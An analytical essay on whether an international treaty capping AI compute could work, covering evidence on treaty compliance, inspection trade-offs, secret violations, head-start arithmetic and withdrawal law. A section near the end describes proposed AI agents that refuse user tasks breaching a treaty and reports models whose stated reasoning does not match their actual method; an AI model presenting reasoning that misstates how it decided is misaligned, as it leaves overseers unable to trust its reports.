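This seems to count against starting an AI treaty with registers and reports and adding penalties later. But the review is weak evidence about treaties with powerful inspectors, because oversight in many of the treaties it covers is much weaker than a compute cap would involve. Under a human-rights treaty, a government typically sends a committee a report on its own conduct, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft would send foreign inspectors to the data centre with the power to refuse a training run.

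The result on enforcement fits what Downs and colleagues would predict, but it has its own problem because states choose which treaties include penalties. Enforcement will look more effective than it is if states accept penalties only for rules they already mean to follow, and less effective if they save penalties for the rules they are most tempted to break.

The pooled results also don't measure how much behaviour changed. Hoffman and colleagues had to combine studies of trade volumes, torture and child labour, so they converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). If one study finds that a treaty cut violations by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5, its Z is 4. If another finds a cut of 20 points, with a standard error of 10, its Z is 2. The first treaty gets the higher score, despite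 its smaller estimated effect, because researchers measured that effect more precisely.

Another objection is that an average over a whole field can hide a treaty that works. The review covers 53 treaties, while Poirier and Hoffman put the world's total at over 250,000. They also write that many treaties outside trade either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show a benefit. I think this more cautious claim is better supported than "mostly failed".

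A researcher who worked on the review told the magazine Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries appear to have more impact, perhaps because their members already think alike. This does not show that a deal between the United States and China would work better than a UN treaty, because those two governments do not think alike and the review left out two-country treaties.

Poirier and Hoffman also found larger effects around the time of signing than at ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiating a treaty changes what governments regard as normal. Governments may instead change course for their own reasons and sign at about the same time.

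### How selection inflates an effect

Researchers call this the selection problem. States choose their treaties, so members and non-members differ before the treaty does anything.

In a hypothetical example, a treaty limiting large training runs has no effect on what any of 100 states do. Fifty of the states are cautious, and 10% of them would exceed the limit. The other 50 are ambitious, and 70% of them would exceed it. Most of the cautious states join the treaty, and most of the ambitious ones stay out.

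| | Cautious states | Ambitious states | Share exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40, of which 4 exceed it | 10, of which 7 exceed it | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Non-members | 10, of which 1 exceeds it | 40, of which 28 exceed it | 29 of 50 (58%) |

Members look 36 percentage points better even though the treaty did nothing. If membership lowered each group's rate by 10 points, the gap would grow to 46 points, and a careless researcher would credit the treaty with all 46.

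To isolate a treaty's effect, researchers would need to compare cautious members with cautious non-members, but no database records how cautious a government is. They can control for wealth, trade or type of government instead, but they have to hope that these capture most of the difference.

### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

The best-known argument about selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF publishes data on which countries restrict payments, so researchers can see fairly clearly who complies.

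In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) studied 133 countries and controlled for economic conditions such as growth, reserves and swings in trade prices. A country that had not accepted Article VIII had an estimated 87% chance of imposing restrictions, compared with 69% for a similar country that had accepted it. The gap peaked at about 27 points two years after a country's last restriction and had almost disappeared by the sixth year.

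The International Monetary Fund rarely punished countries, and those that borrowed from it were more likely to restrict international payments. Simmons therefore attributes compliance to pressure from investors and traders, who prefer countries that keep their commitments. Countries with a strong rule of law complied much better, while democracy by itself made little difference.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26%) and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%), a raw gap of 50 percentage points. But much of the improvement came before countries signed. Among those that eventually did, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. The Fund usually encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

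Von Stein then modelled the decision to sign together with later behaviour. Countries that were more likely to sign than their economic data would predict were also less likely than predicted to impose restrictions. Something unmeasured, perhaps a real commitment to open markets, seemed to drive both. After adjusting for it, von Stein estimated that signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. On this account, Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because joining takes enough effort to keep out governments that don't intend to comply.

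Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. A government that expects others to judge it after it signs may start complying beforehand, in which case the treaty caused some of the early improvement. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable.

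They then changed von Stein's assumptions one at a time. Correcting for selection lowered the estimated effect only from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year, and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second. Most of the disagreement with the original study came from other choices, especially how to account for the time since a country's last restriction.

In their own analysis, they paired new members with non-members that had a similar economy, a similar record of restrictions, and similar signs of political will, such as membership of the world trade system. They found suitable partners for 42 to 47 of the 66 new members. In the year after signing, membership lowered the chance of restrictions by 24.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1. Matching cannot rule out unmeasured differences, which was von Stein's original objection.

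A modest constraint in the first year or two seems more likely than none, but the interval is wide enough to include almost any effect from slight to major. It is this wide even though the case is unusually favourable for research, with 133 countries, three decades of data and a rule that is easy to check.

This case also favoured compliance, because the investors a government wanted to attract benefited when it kept the rule. Under a compute cap, investors in a leading AI company could profit enormously from a violation, so they would be much less likely to punish it.

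### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers have far less evidence on security treaties. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed the quantitative studies of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, 6 of the 13 studies they reviewed linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

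Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to correct for selection. They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and compared parties with non-parties that had a similar inclination. States that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

This is the most encouraging statistical result for a compute cap, because it concerns a dangerous technology with civilian uses, but the evidence is thin. Fewer than two dozen states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so recoding one or two of them can change the result. Almost every state has joined the treaty, which leaves few non-parties for comparison. The treaty also coincided with American security guarantees and controls on nuclear exports, which gave many of the same states other reasons not to build nuclear weapons.

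CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Selection would explain part of that record, because states that wanted the option of building nuclear weapons could stay out of the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted that option, never joined, and built nuclear weapons.

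### Human-rights treaties

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, examined 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas of human-rights law. Countries that had ratified treaties generally behaved better than those that had not, but violations were common. Once Hathaway controlled for other influences, countries that had ratified sometimes behaved worse than expected. The torture records of parties to the UN convention against torture were almost indistinguishable from those of non-parties.

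One explanation is that repressive governments ratify for show. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* calls the result a "paradox of empty promises", in which campaigners later use the promises against the governments that made them. Poirier and Hoffman suggest governments may sign to win diplomatic rewards. Nielsen and Simmons looked for such rewards and found almost no evidence that other countries gave them.

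Later researchers also questioned the measurements. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors had become stricter over the decades, so a country could improve and still get the same score, which would hide a treaty's benefits. Chilton and Posner warn in *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018) that long-term trends can have the opposite effect, making a treaty look effective when conditions were already improving.

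Results also differ between treaties, which a pooled average for human rights would conceal. PoliSciData's *Treaty Preferences Reveal True Impact of International Agreements?* summarises a study that adjusted for states' willingness to join. The study found that the convention on discrimination against women improved women's rights, while the conventions on torture and on civil and political rights had no notable effect.

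The record of human-rights treaties probably understates how well states would comply with an AI cap. When a government tortures its own citizens, other governments lose little and seldom retaliate. If a state secretly trained a model far above the cap, its rivals would feel directly threatened and have a strong reason to respond.

### Which kind of treaty an AI cap resembles

A compute cap might belong with trade treaties, the class that works, because it would regulate companies and commerce. But even for trade treaties, the evidence was disputed for years. In 2004, Andrew Rose found little sign that membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor increased trade. A newer meta-analysis, *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and found a positive effect on average, though the estimates varied widely.

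But trade treaties have an advantage that a cap lacks. When two countries cut tariffs, exporters in both start earning more within months and will lobby to keep the deal. If one country cheats, the other can raise its own tariffs. A cap would cost companies revenue without an early gain. If one state cheats, the others can resume training in response, but that would bring back the danger the cap was meant to reduce.

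The tobacco treaty is a closer match in one way, because it is meant to restrain a profitable commercial product. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2019) compared cigarette consumption before and after countries adopted the treaty in 2003 and found no significant change in how fast global consumption was falling. Consumption fell faster than projected in rich countries and rose above projections in poorer ones. Tobacco differs from AI because it mostly harms a country's own smokers, so one country's failure to control it puts other countries at little risk.

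A cap therefore gives states incentives more like those of arms control or environmental treaties than those of trade agreements. Reserving chips and models for members would bring the incentives somewhat closer to those of trade agreements, because a state that lost its chip supply the month after a violation would suffer a loss similar to losing an export market. That threat would do little to deter the United States, though.

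### The strongest states

These studies offer little evidence of how the United States and China would treat a limit on themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets both keep nuclear weapons, which Argentina called "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Statistical studies of whether the treaty stops states from getting the bomb therefore don't test its effect on either country. The United States accepted Article VIII in 1946, two decades before Simmons's data begin, so the data don't cover its behavior without the obligation.

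More data would not solve this, because the two leading AI states have no similar non-members to compare them with. Comparing the same states before and after a treaty could also mislead. Scher and colleagues' draft lets developers keep the models they already have, which gives them a reason to rush through large training runs before it takes effect. A comparison of the year before the cap with the year after would show a steep fall in large runs, but partly because the rush had ended.

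Average effects also matter less when a single violation could be disastrous. In the smallest estimates that Simmons and Hopkins discuss, Article VIII still cuts a country's chance of returning to restrictions from 24% to 11%, a good result for a monetary rule. Suppose, for illustration, that a cap produced the same reduction in each of two leading AI states' yearly chance of violating it, and that the two states decided independently. Over five years, the chance of at least one violation would fall only from 94% to 69%.

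## Breaking the limit: secret violation and failure to enforce at home

Some state would probably break even a cap that deterred most violations, and the other parties would have to decide how to respond. If inspectors find an unapproved training run in Ruritania, the government may be cheating, may have lost control of the company responsible, or may think the run is legal.

Threats may stop a government from cheating deliberately, but they do little when a government breaks the limit because its regulator is weak or because it reads the rule differently. A government with a weak regulator needs help enforcing the limit, and a dispute over the rule's meaning needs a ruling. If the other parties punished honest misreadings, states would learn not to declare borderline training runs.

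International law makes some of these distinctions. A state is responsible for what its officials do in their official roles, even when provincial officials disobey the national government, so Ruritania could not escape responsibility by blaming a governor who had protected the company. A state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, so a treaty has to require governments both to refrain from illegal training runs and to stop their companies from conducting them.

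Finding out who ordered an illegal training run could take months, and the model would be equally dangerous whoever was responsible. A sensible treaty would therefore require the run to be halted first and blame to be settled afterwards. It would also provide for leniency when governments report violations by their own companies. Otherwise, a ministry that discovered an illegal run would have a good reason to help hide it.

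### Why states refuse inspections

Secret violations would be easier to catch if inspectors could go anywhere, but states rarely allow that. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the refusals with a model of two states, one that might arm and a rival that wants to stop it. With Ruritania as the state that might arm, the argument goes:

1. Without a deal, Ruritania arms. Its rival arms in response, attacks, or puts up with a stronger Ruritania.
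2. All of this is expensive, so both would gain from a deal in which Ruritania does not arm and its rival offers it better terms in their other disputes.
3. Ruritania will cheat unless its rival is likely enough to notice, so the deal needs a minimum level of monitoring.
4. If satellites and spies can provide that minimum, the deal needs no inspections.
5. If they cannot, Ruritania has to open up, which may also show its rival how to attack it or out-arm it.
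6. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum.
7. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

The minimum comes from an inequality. Ruritania keeps the deal if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer Ruritania for complying, W is how much better off it would be with the weapons than under punishment, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future slightly. The left side is what Ruritania expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

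Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 20%, S is 20, k is 1 and δ is almost 1. If W is 50, monitors need about a 31% chance of detection in each period. For a more powerful weapon, with W at 80, they need about a 69% chance. If any inspection with more than a 50% chance of detection would reveal too much, the states can make a deal about the weaker weapon but not about the stronger one.

If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible in this model, however great the temptation. The states could make inspections thorough enough that the rival would see any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This is more hopeful than Downs and colleagues' view that a large enough gain defeats any punishment. But the model assumes arming takes many periods, so the rival can react before Ruritania finishes. A three-month training run would fit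 that assumption if inspectors noticed it within days, but not if they visited twice a year.

The trade-off helps to explain which weapons states limited between the world wars. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so governments could count them without inspections, and the naval treaties limited them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

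In the late 1980s, negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eased the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. The United States had first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, but then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The later plan gave inspectors access to only one production facility, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

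Governments can badly misread a refusal to admit inspectors, as happened with Iraq in the 1990s. To confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both hid the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that keeps inspectors out of an AI laboratory may likewise be protecting something other than an illegal training run.

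Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, because distrust and ambition also contributed to all of these races.

### What inspectors would learn in an AI laboratory

AI laboratories look like a hard case for this theory. Civilian and military models can look alike, and satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing. A cap would therefore probably need inspectors or a technical substitute. Laboratories also keep their most valuable secrets next to the evidence that inspectors need. Someone who reads training code to check the size of a run will also see the methods that made the model good, and can remember them without copying any files.

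How much an inspection reveals depends on the rule it checks. Counting chips reveals fairly little. Scher and colleagues' draft also requires developers to hand over the code and data for medium-sized runs, which would reveal far more. Interviews to enforce its research ban might reveal the most. A treaty that limited only the number of chips at each site would pass Coe and Vaynman's test more easily but restrict AI development much less.

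The United States and China would have different reasons to worry about inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them, which favours the United States. But American laboratories are ahead, so their methods are more worth copying.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the two governments could check on each other. The first step would be to locate the chips. Inspectors could count the existing chips and install cameras straight away, while future chips could report their own location. Data centres could keep records of their computing work, and a facility that both sides trusted could re-run some of it to check the records. Interviews and whistleblower programmes would help verify almost any rule.

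Scher and Thiergart think that verification is likely feasible with enough political will, but that most verification methods first need years of research. Until then, they suggest, physical access can often replace the missing technology. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that states will resist this substitution, because the methods that are ready now are mostly the ones that reveal the most about the state being inspected.

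Better hardware might eventually help verify compliance with AI limits, as the missile sensor did for missile limits in the 1980s. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to AI chips, which could confirm that a chip is following agreed rules. An international body would set the design, oversee production and keep a register of chips, while national intelligence agencies would keep looking for violations. Rival blocs could each build overlapping parts of the security hardware, so that neither had to trust the other's work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Governments would still have to agree on the design, which could take longer than the engineering.

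A neutral monitor could also reduce the trade-off by telling the other parties only whether a state was complying. But states would have to believe that nobody had infiltrated the monitor, and Iraq's experience gives them a reason to doubt it.

### Two violations that lasted for years

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans developing or stockpiling biological weapons. Soon afterwards, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a huge weapons programme behind ordinary pharmaceutical work. The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

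In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union the next year of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they did not want to weaken him. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

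The lack of inspections also let Soviet scientists assume that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later said that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured former American weapons sites in 1991 and found none. Inspections can therefore detect cheating and also remove one motive for it.

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and before 1991 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. Meanwhile, Iraq worked on a bomb in undeclared buildings, some of them at a research centre that the inspectors visited. The agency could have asked for special inspections elsewhere but had not. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq hid the extent and progress of the programme from the United States and came very close to getting nuclear weapons. Inspectors uncovered most of the programme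 only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to give them much wider access. Even then, parts stayed hidden for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

A compute cap with strong verification should do better than either system. Large training runs need thousands of chips from a few manufacturers, while a laboratory can make anthrax with much less. Scher and colleagues also propose inspections of undeclared sites, which might have exposed the Iraqi programme, though the United States and China could each veto an inspection. But AI violations would also have to be caught sooner. Even if inspectors caught one in a tenth of the time the world took to confirm the Soviet violation, they would need almost two years.

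### The violator's head start

A secret violator keeps gaining on the other parties until they find out and do something about it:

head start = time to detect + time to respond

A violator that began behind its rival ends up ahead only if its head start is longer than the gap between them. The commonly cited seven-month gap between American and Chinese models is an average from Epoch AI, a research group. The gap varied between four and 14 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, the period the average covers.

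Estimates from 2026 differ on how far Chinese models are behind the frontier. In the spring, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The newest estimate, in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, is that the gap could grow to nine months because Chinese companies are finding it harder to rent advanced chips and learn from American models.

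The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. An analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle, cited in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, puts Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. All of these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. A treaty would also have to deal with unreleased models, where the gap could be quite different.

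The table assumes that American developers stop at a cap while China secretly continues at its usual pace. The detection and response times are invented.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to respond | Head start | If the US began 4 months ahead | If the US began 9 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast detection, fast response | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | US ahead by 1 month | US ahead by 6 months |
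| Fast detection, slow response | 2 months | 6 months | 8 months | China ahead by 4 months | US ahead by 1 month |
| Slow detection | 9 months | 3 months | 12 months | China ahead by 8 months | China ahead by 3 months |

Governments can take as long to respond to a violation as to detect it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The quiet diplomacy over Biopreparat fits this pattern. So does the United States' handling of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which it left in 2019, five years after first publicly accusing Russia of a breach.

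Even if a government quickly decides to respond by training its own model, preparing and completing a large run could easily take four months. If the lead is seven months, inspectors would have to catch the violation within three. A government could respond faster by agreeing in advance what evidence would release it from the cap, and by keeping a training run ready to start.

A fast response can also stop the run before it produces a useful model. If inspectors find Ruritania's three-month run after one month and the chips are shut down a month later, the company has spent a large sum on a partly trained model. If the response takes six months, the company finishes the model, and Ruritania may be able to keep it.

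A state can also benefit without overtaking anyone. In the table's second case, China cuts the American lead from nine months to one month, which Beijing might consider well worth the risk.

The American lead protects the United States, but not China, if the other side cheats. If the United States were nine months ahead and gained an eight-month head start by breaking the cap, it would finish 17 months ahead. China therefore has more reason than the United States to insist on fast detection, but also more reason to fear inspectors, because its system is more closed. The American safety margin would shrink if Chinese developers caught up while complying with the cap.

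The table probably exaggerates what a Chinese violation would achieve, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from, as ChinaTalk's estimates suggest. An American violator would not have that problem. But if AI systems took over more of the research and sped up progress, each month of head start would be worth more to either side.

### When a government cannot control its own laboratories

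*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the most dangerous kinds of AI development for 20 years. It relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can halt training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. This design suits China badly, because Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and the government. A regulator that found a violation by a favoured company could come under pressure from national leaders, local officials and the company itself. China's AI regulators also tend to enforce their rules unevenly, in campaigns that follow political priorities.

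Local officials are another weak point. Beijing sets national policy but leaves much of the enforcement to local governments, which it has long rewarded for growth and investment. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Local governments could protect AI companies in similar ways. For example, Anhui province strongly backs the speech-technology company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built much of its development around data centres.

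The pollution campaign suggests that a treaty should call for competent central inspectors in China instead of independent regulators. China's civil nuclear industry already works somewhat like this, with the International Atomic Energy Agency carrying out inspections alongside Chinese agencies in Party-led ministries. Foreign experts could also train and equip local regulators, which would help honest officials and let outsiders see how enforcement was going.

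Central control would help Beijing discipline a province, but it would also make it easier for Beijing to cheat, because no independent regulator could object. Funding and training Chinese regulators would therefore not replace checks on the central government.

Democracies can fail to control their companies too. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars that cheated on emissions tests, and American regulators, not German ones, exposed the company in 2015. An American AI regulator might be similarly reluctant to stop a company that employed thousands of voters or supplied the Pentagon. Foreign inspectors would have less reason to be lenient, though an accused government could more easily dismiss their findings as politically motivated.

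How a government behaves after a warning is probably the best evidence of whether it lacks control or is cheating. If Ruritania sends in its own inspectors, shuts down the training run and shares the records, the other parties should offer help. If it delays while more chips arrive at the site, they should assume that it approves of the run. They can set a short deadline for this test, but each day they wait delays their response.

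### AI agents that refuse to break treaties

AI might prevent some violations. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their users except when an instruction would breach a particular treaty. Before accepting a task, the agent would look for relevant clauses, consider plausible readings and, if the text was unclear, consult the rulings of an arbitration body. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that chance was too high, as it would if asked to help set up Ruritania's illegal run.

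The proposal could ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because states would need fewer intrusive inspections if they could rely on one another's agents to obey the treaty. It also addresses a new danger: a government that replaced its engineers with AI agents would have fewer people who could expose a violation. Much of what the world learned about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came from human defectors, but *Treaty-Following AI* points out that agents loyal only to their users would be less likely to leak or blow the whistle.

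AI systems can already do some of the legal work. In a 2025 international moot court competition, AI-written arguments received average to superior scores, although judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. A harder problem is that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested several models, which correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law but then didn't use that method. Whoever trains an agent could also bias it towards legal interpretations that suit their own government.

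Each state would also need proof that the other's agents had the agreed instructions and followed them. This could require access to the other state's AI systems, which would bring back the secrecy problem that the agents were meant to reduce. The proposal also focuses on agents that governments deploy and sets aside those of private companies, which do most frontier training.

Scher and Thiergart consider a similar idea, in which developers would build models to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research but could be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

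## Withdrawal from the agreement

A state that no longer wants to obey the cap can give notice and leave instead of cheating, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Once the notice period ends, the state can legally allow a training run of any size. The other parties then have no violation to punish, even though the resulting model may be just as dangerous to them as one trained illegally.

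### What the law allows

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state can leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. The United States never ratified the Convention but treats much of it as customary law. Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that a withdrawal that violates the treaty's exit terms has no legal effect, so a state that stops complying after one remains a party and may be in breach.

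If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that states cannot leave. A state may leave only if the parties meant to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must then give twelve months' notice. Whether the nature of an AI cap implies such a right is debatable. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was drafting the rule for the UN's International Law Commission, listed commercial treaties as ones a state may leave and disarmament treaties as ones it may not. A cap on a dual-use technology resembles both, and the final text of Article 56 includes neither of his lists.

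In 1997, North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General considered that withdrawal required the consent of every other party, and Denmark refused. Three years later, North Korea submitted an overdue report under the covenant, apparently accepting that it was still bound.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Finke suggests that an AI agreement might meet this test if a non-party gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties. But negotiators would almost certainly foresee that possibility,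 which would make Article 62 hard to use. The International Court of Justice has also applied the rule strictly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's argument that political and economic changes had released it from a 1977 treaty on dams on the Danube.

Arms-control treaties often let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, a clause that Scher and colleagues borrow for their draft agreement. The state has to explain what those events are, but it is usually the sole judge of whether they have jeopardised its interests.

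The notice period, usually six or twelve months, is a more substantial restriction. An oversized training run during that time is still a violation, and remains one after the state leaves. The same principle let the International Criminal Court pursue killings in the Philippines that predated the country's exit. A state can also revoke its notice before it takes effect.

A state that suspends a treaty, rather than withdrawing from it, stops performing some or all of its obligations but remains a party. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this in response to a serious breach by another party. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as it might in a disarmament treaty, any other party can suspend the treaty for itself. This rule would probably apply if the United States or China broke a compute cap, so the other parties could lawfully stop complying without withdrawing.

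Some treaties also let a state temporarily suspend its obligations because of domestic problems. Members of the GATT trade agreement used such an escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. These clauses are poorly suited to limits on AI because a model trained during a six-month suspension still exists afterwards, whereas a government can lower an emergency tariff when the emergency ends.

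### How often states leave

States withdraw from treaties fairly regularly, but they join them far more often. Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, or 3.5%, had any withdrawals. Some withdrawals were administrative, such as leaving an outdated labour convention or replacing an agreement with a newer version.

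Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, used a narrower definition that excludes withdrawals coordinated with other states, and found 572 withdrawals between 1945 and 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications. Neither count is much help in predicting how many states would leave a strict cap on AI development. If Downs and colleagues are right that states mostly sign treaties that are easy to obey, most of these treaties gave their members little reason to leave.

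Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) counts 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. States were more likely to leave when their policy preferences had diverged from other members' and when their power was declining. A declining state expects its bargaining position to worsen, so it has a reason to threaten to leave while other members still take the threat seriously. By the same logic, the United States might be most tempted to threaten to leave an AI agreement when its lead over China was shrinking, although the finding concerns national power in general.

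Nationalism, populism, an organisation's authority and tough enforcement did not consistently predict withdrawal. The enforcement result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a cap with penalties, but states may accept tough enforcement mainly in organisations they already intend to stay in.

By one calculation, states did not carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mostly as a last resort in bargaining. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs for itself, and cancelled its exit before the notice period ended. If the United States gave notice under an AI cap, China might reasonably suspect a bluff but would still have to prepare for a real exit.

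About half of the states that left an organisation later returned. That is less reassuring for an AI agreement, because a state could leave, train the model it wanted and then rejoin. Drafters would have to decide whether a returning state could keep the models it trained while it was outside the agreement.

One state's withdrawal does not usually cause others to leave, but it is more likely to when that state is powerful. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017. An agreement to limit frontier AI development would be more fragile than most organisations, because few parties would want to keep restricting themselves after the United States or China had left.

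Leaving also harms a state's diplomatic relations, though apparently only modestly. Schmidt compared how treaty members and non-members dealt with a departing state before and after 222 exits. In the seven years after an exit, members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing state, while non-members showed no similar change. Exits from security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) finds that states that leave are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, but that leaving economic organisations does them little material harm on average. The United States and China have even less to lose because they hold permanent seats.

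### Withdrawals from arms treaties

North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a notice period can fail. The treaty requires three months' notice, which North Korea gave in March 1993 and then suspended one day before the withdrawal took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the original notice period remained. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

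Many parties do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal, and the treaty's members have never settled the country's status. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite the dispute. A rule that legally voids a defective withdrawal strengthens the other parties' complaint, but they still need a way to act on it.

The United States followed the rules when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited American and Soviet missile defences. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002 and ended the treaty, which had only two parties. Russia called the decision a mistake but signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads with the United States during the notice period. The withdrawal may have done more harm in the longer term, since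 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in 2018 as a response to it. No treaty has replaced the limits on missile defence.

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress, and a federal court dismissed a lawsuit by 32 House members challenging the withdrawal. A president might therefore be able to end an AI treaty alone, even if approving it had taken 67 senators. In 2023, Congress tried to prevent this for NATO by requiring a two-thirds Senate vote or an act of Congress before a president can withdraw. It could pass a similar law for a compute cap, though no court has decided whether such a law is constitutional.

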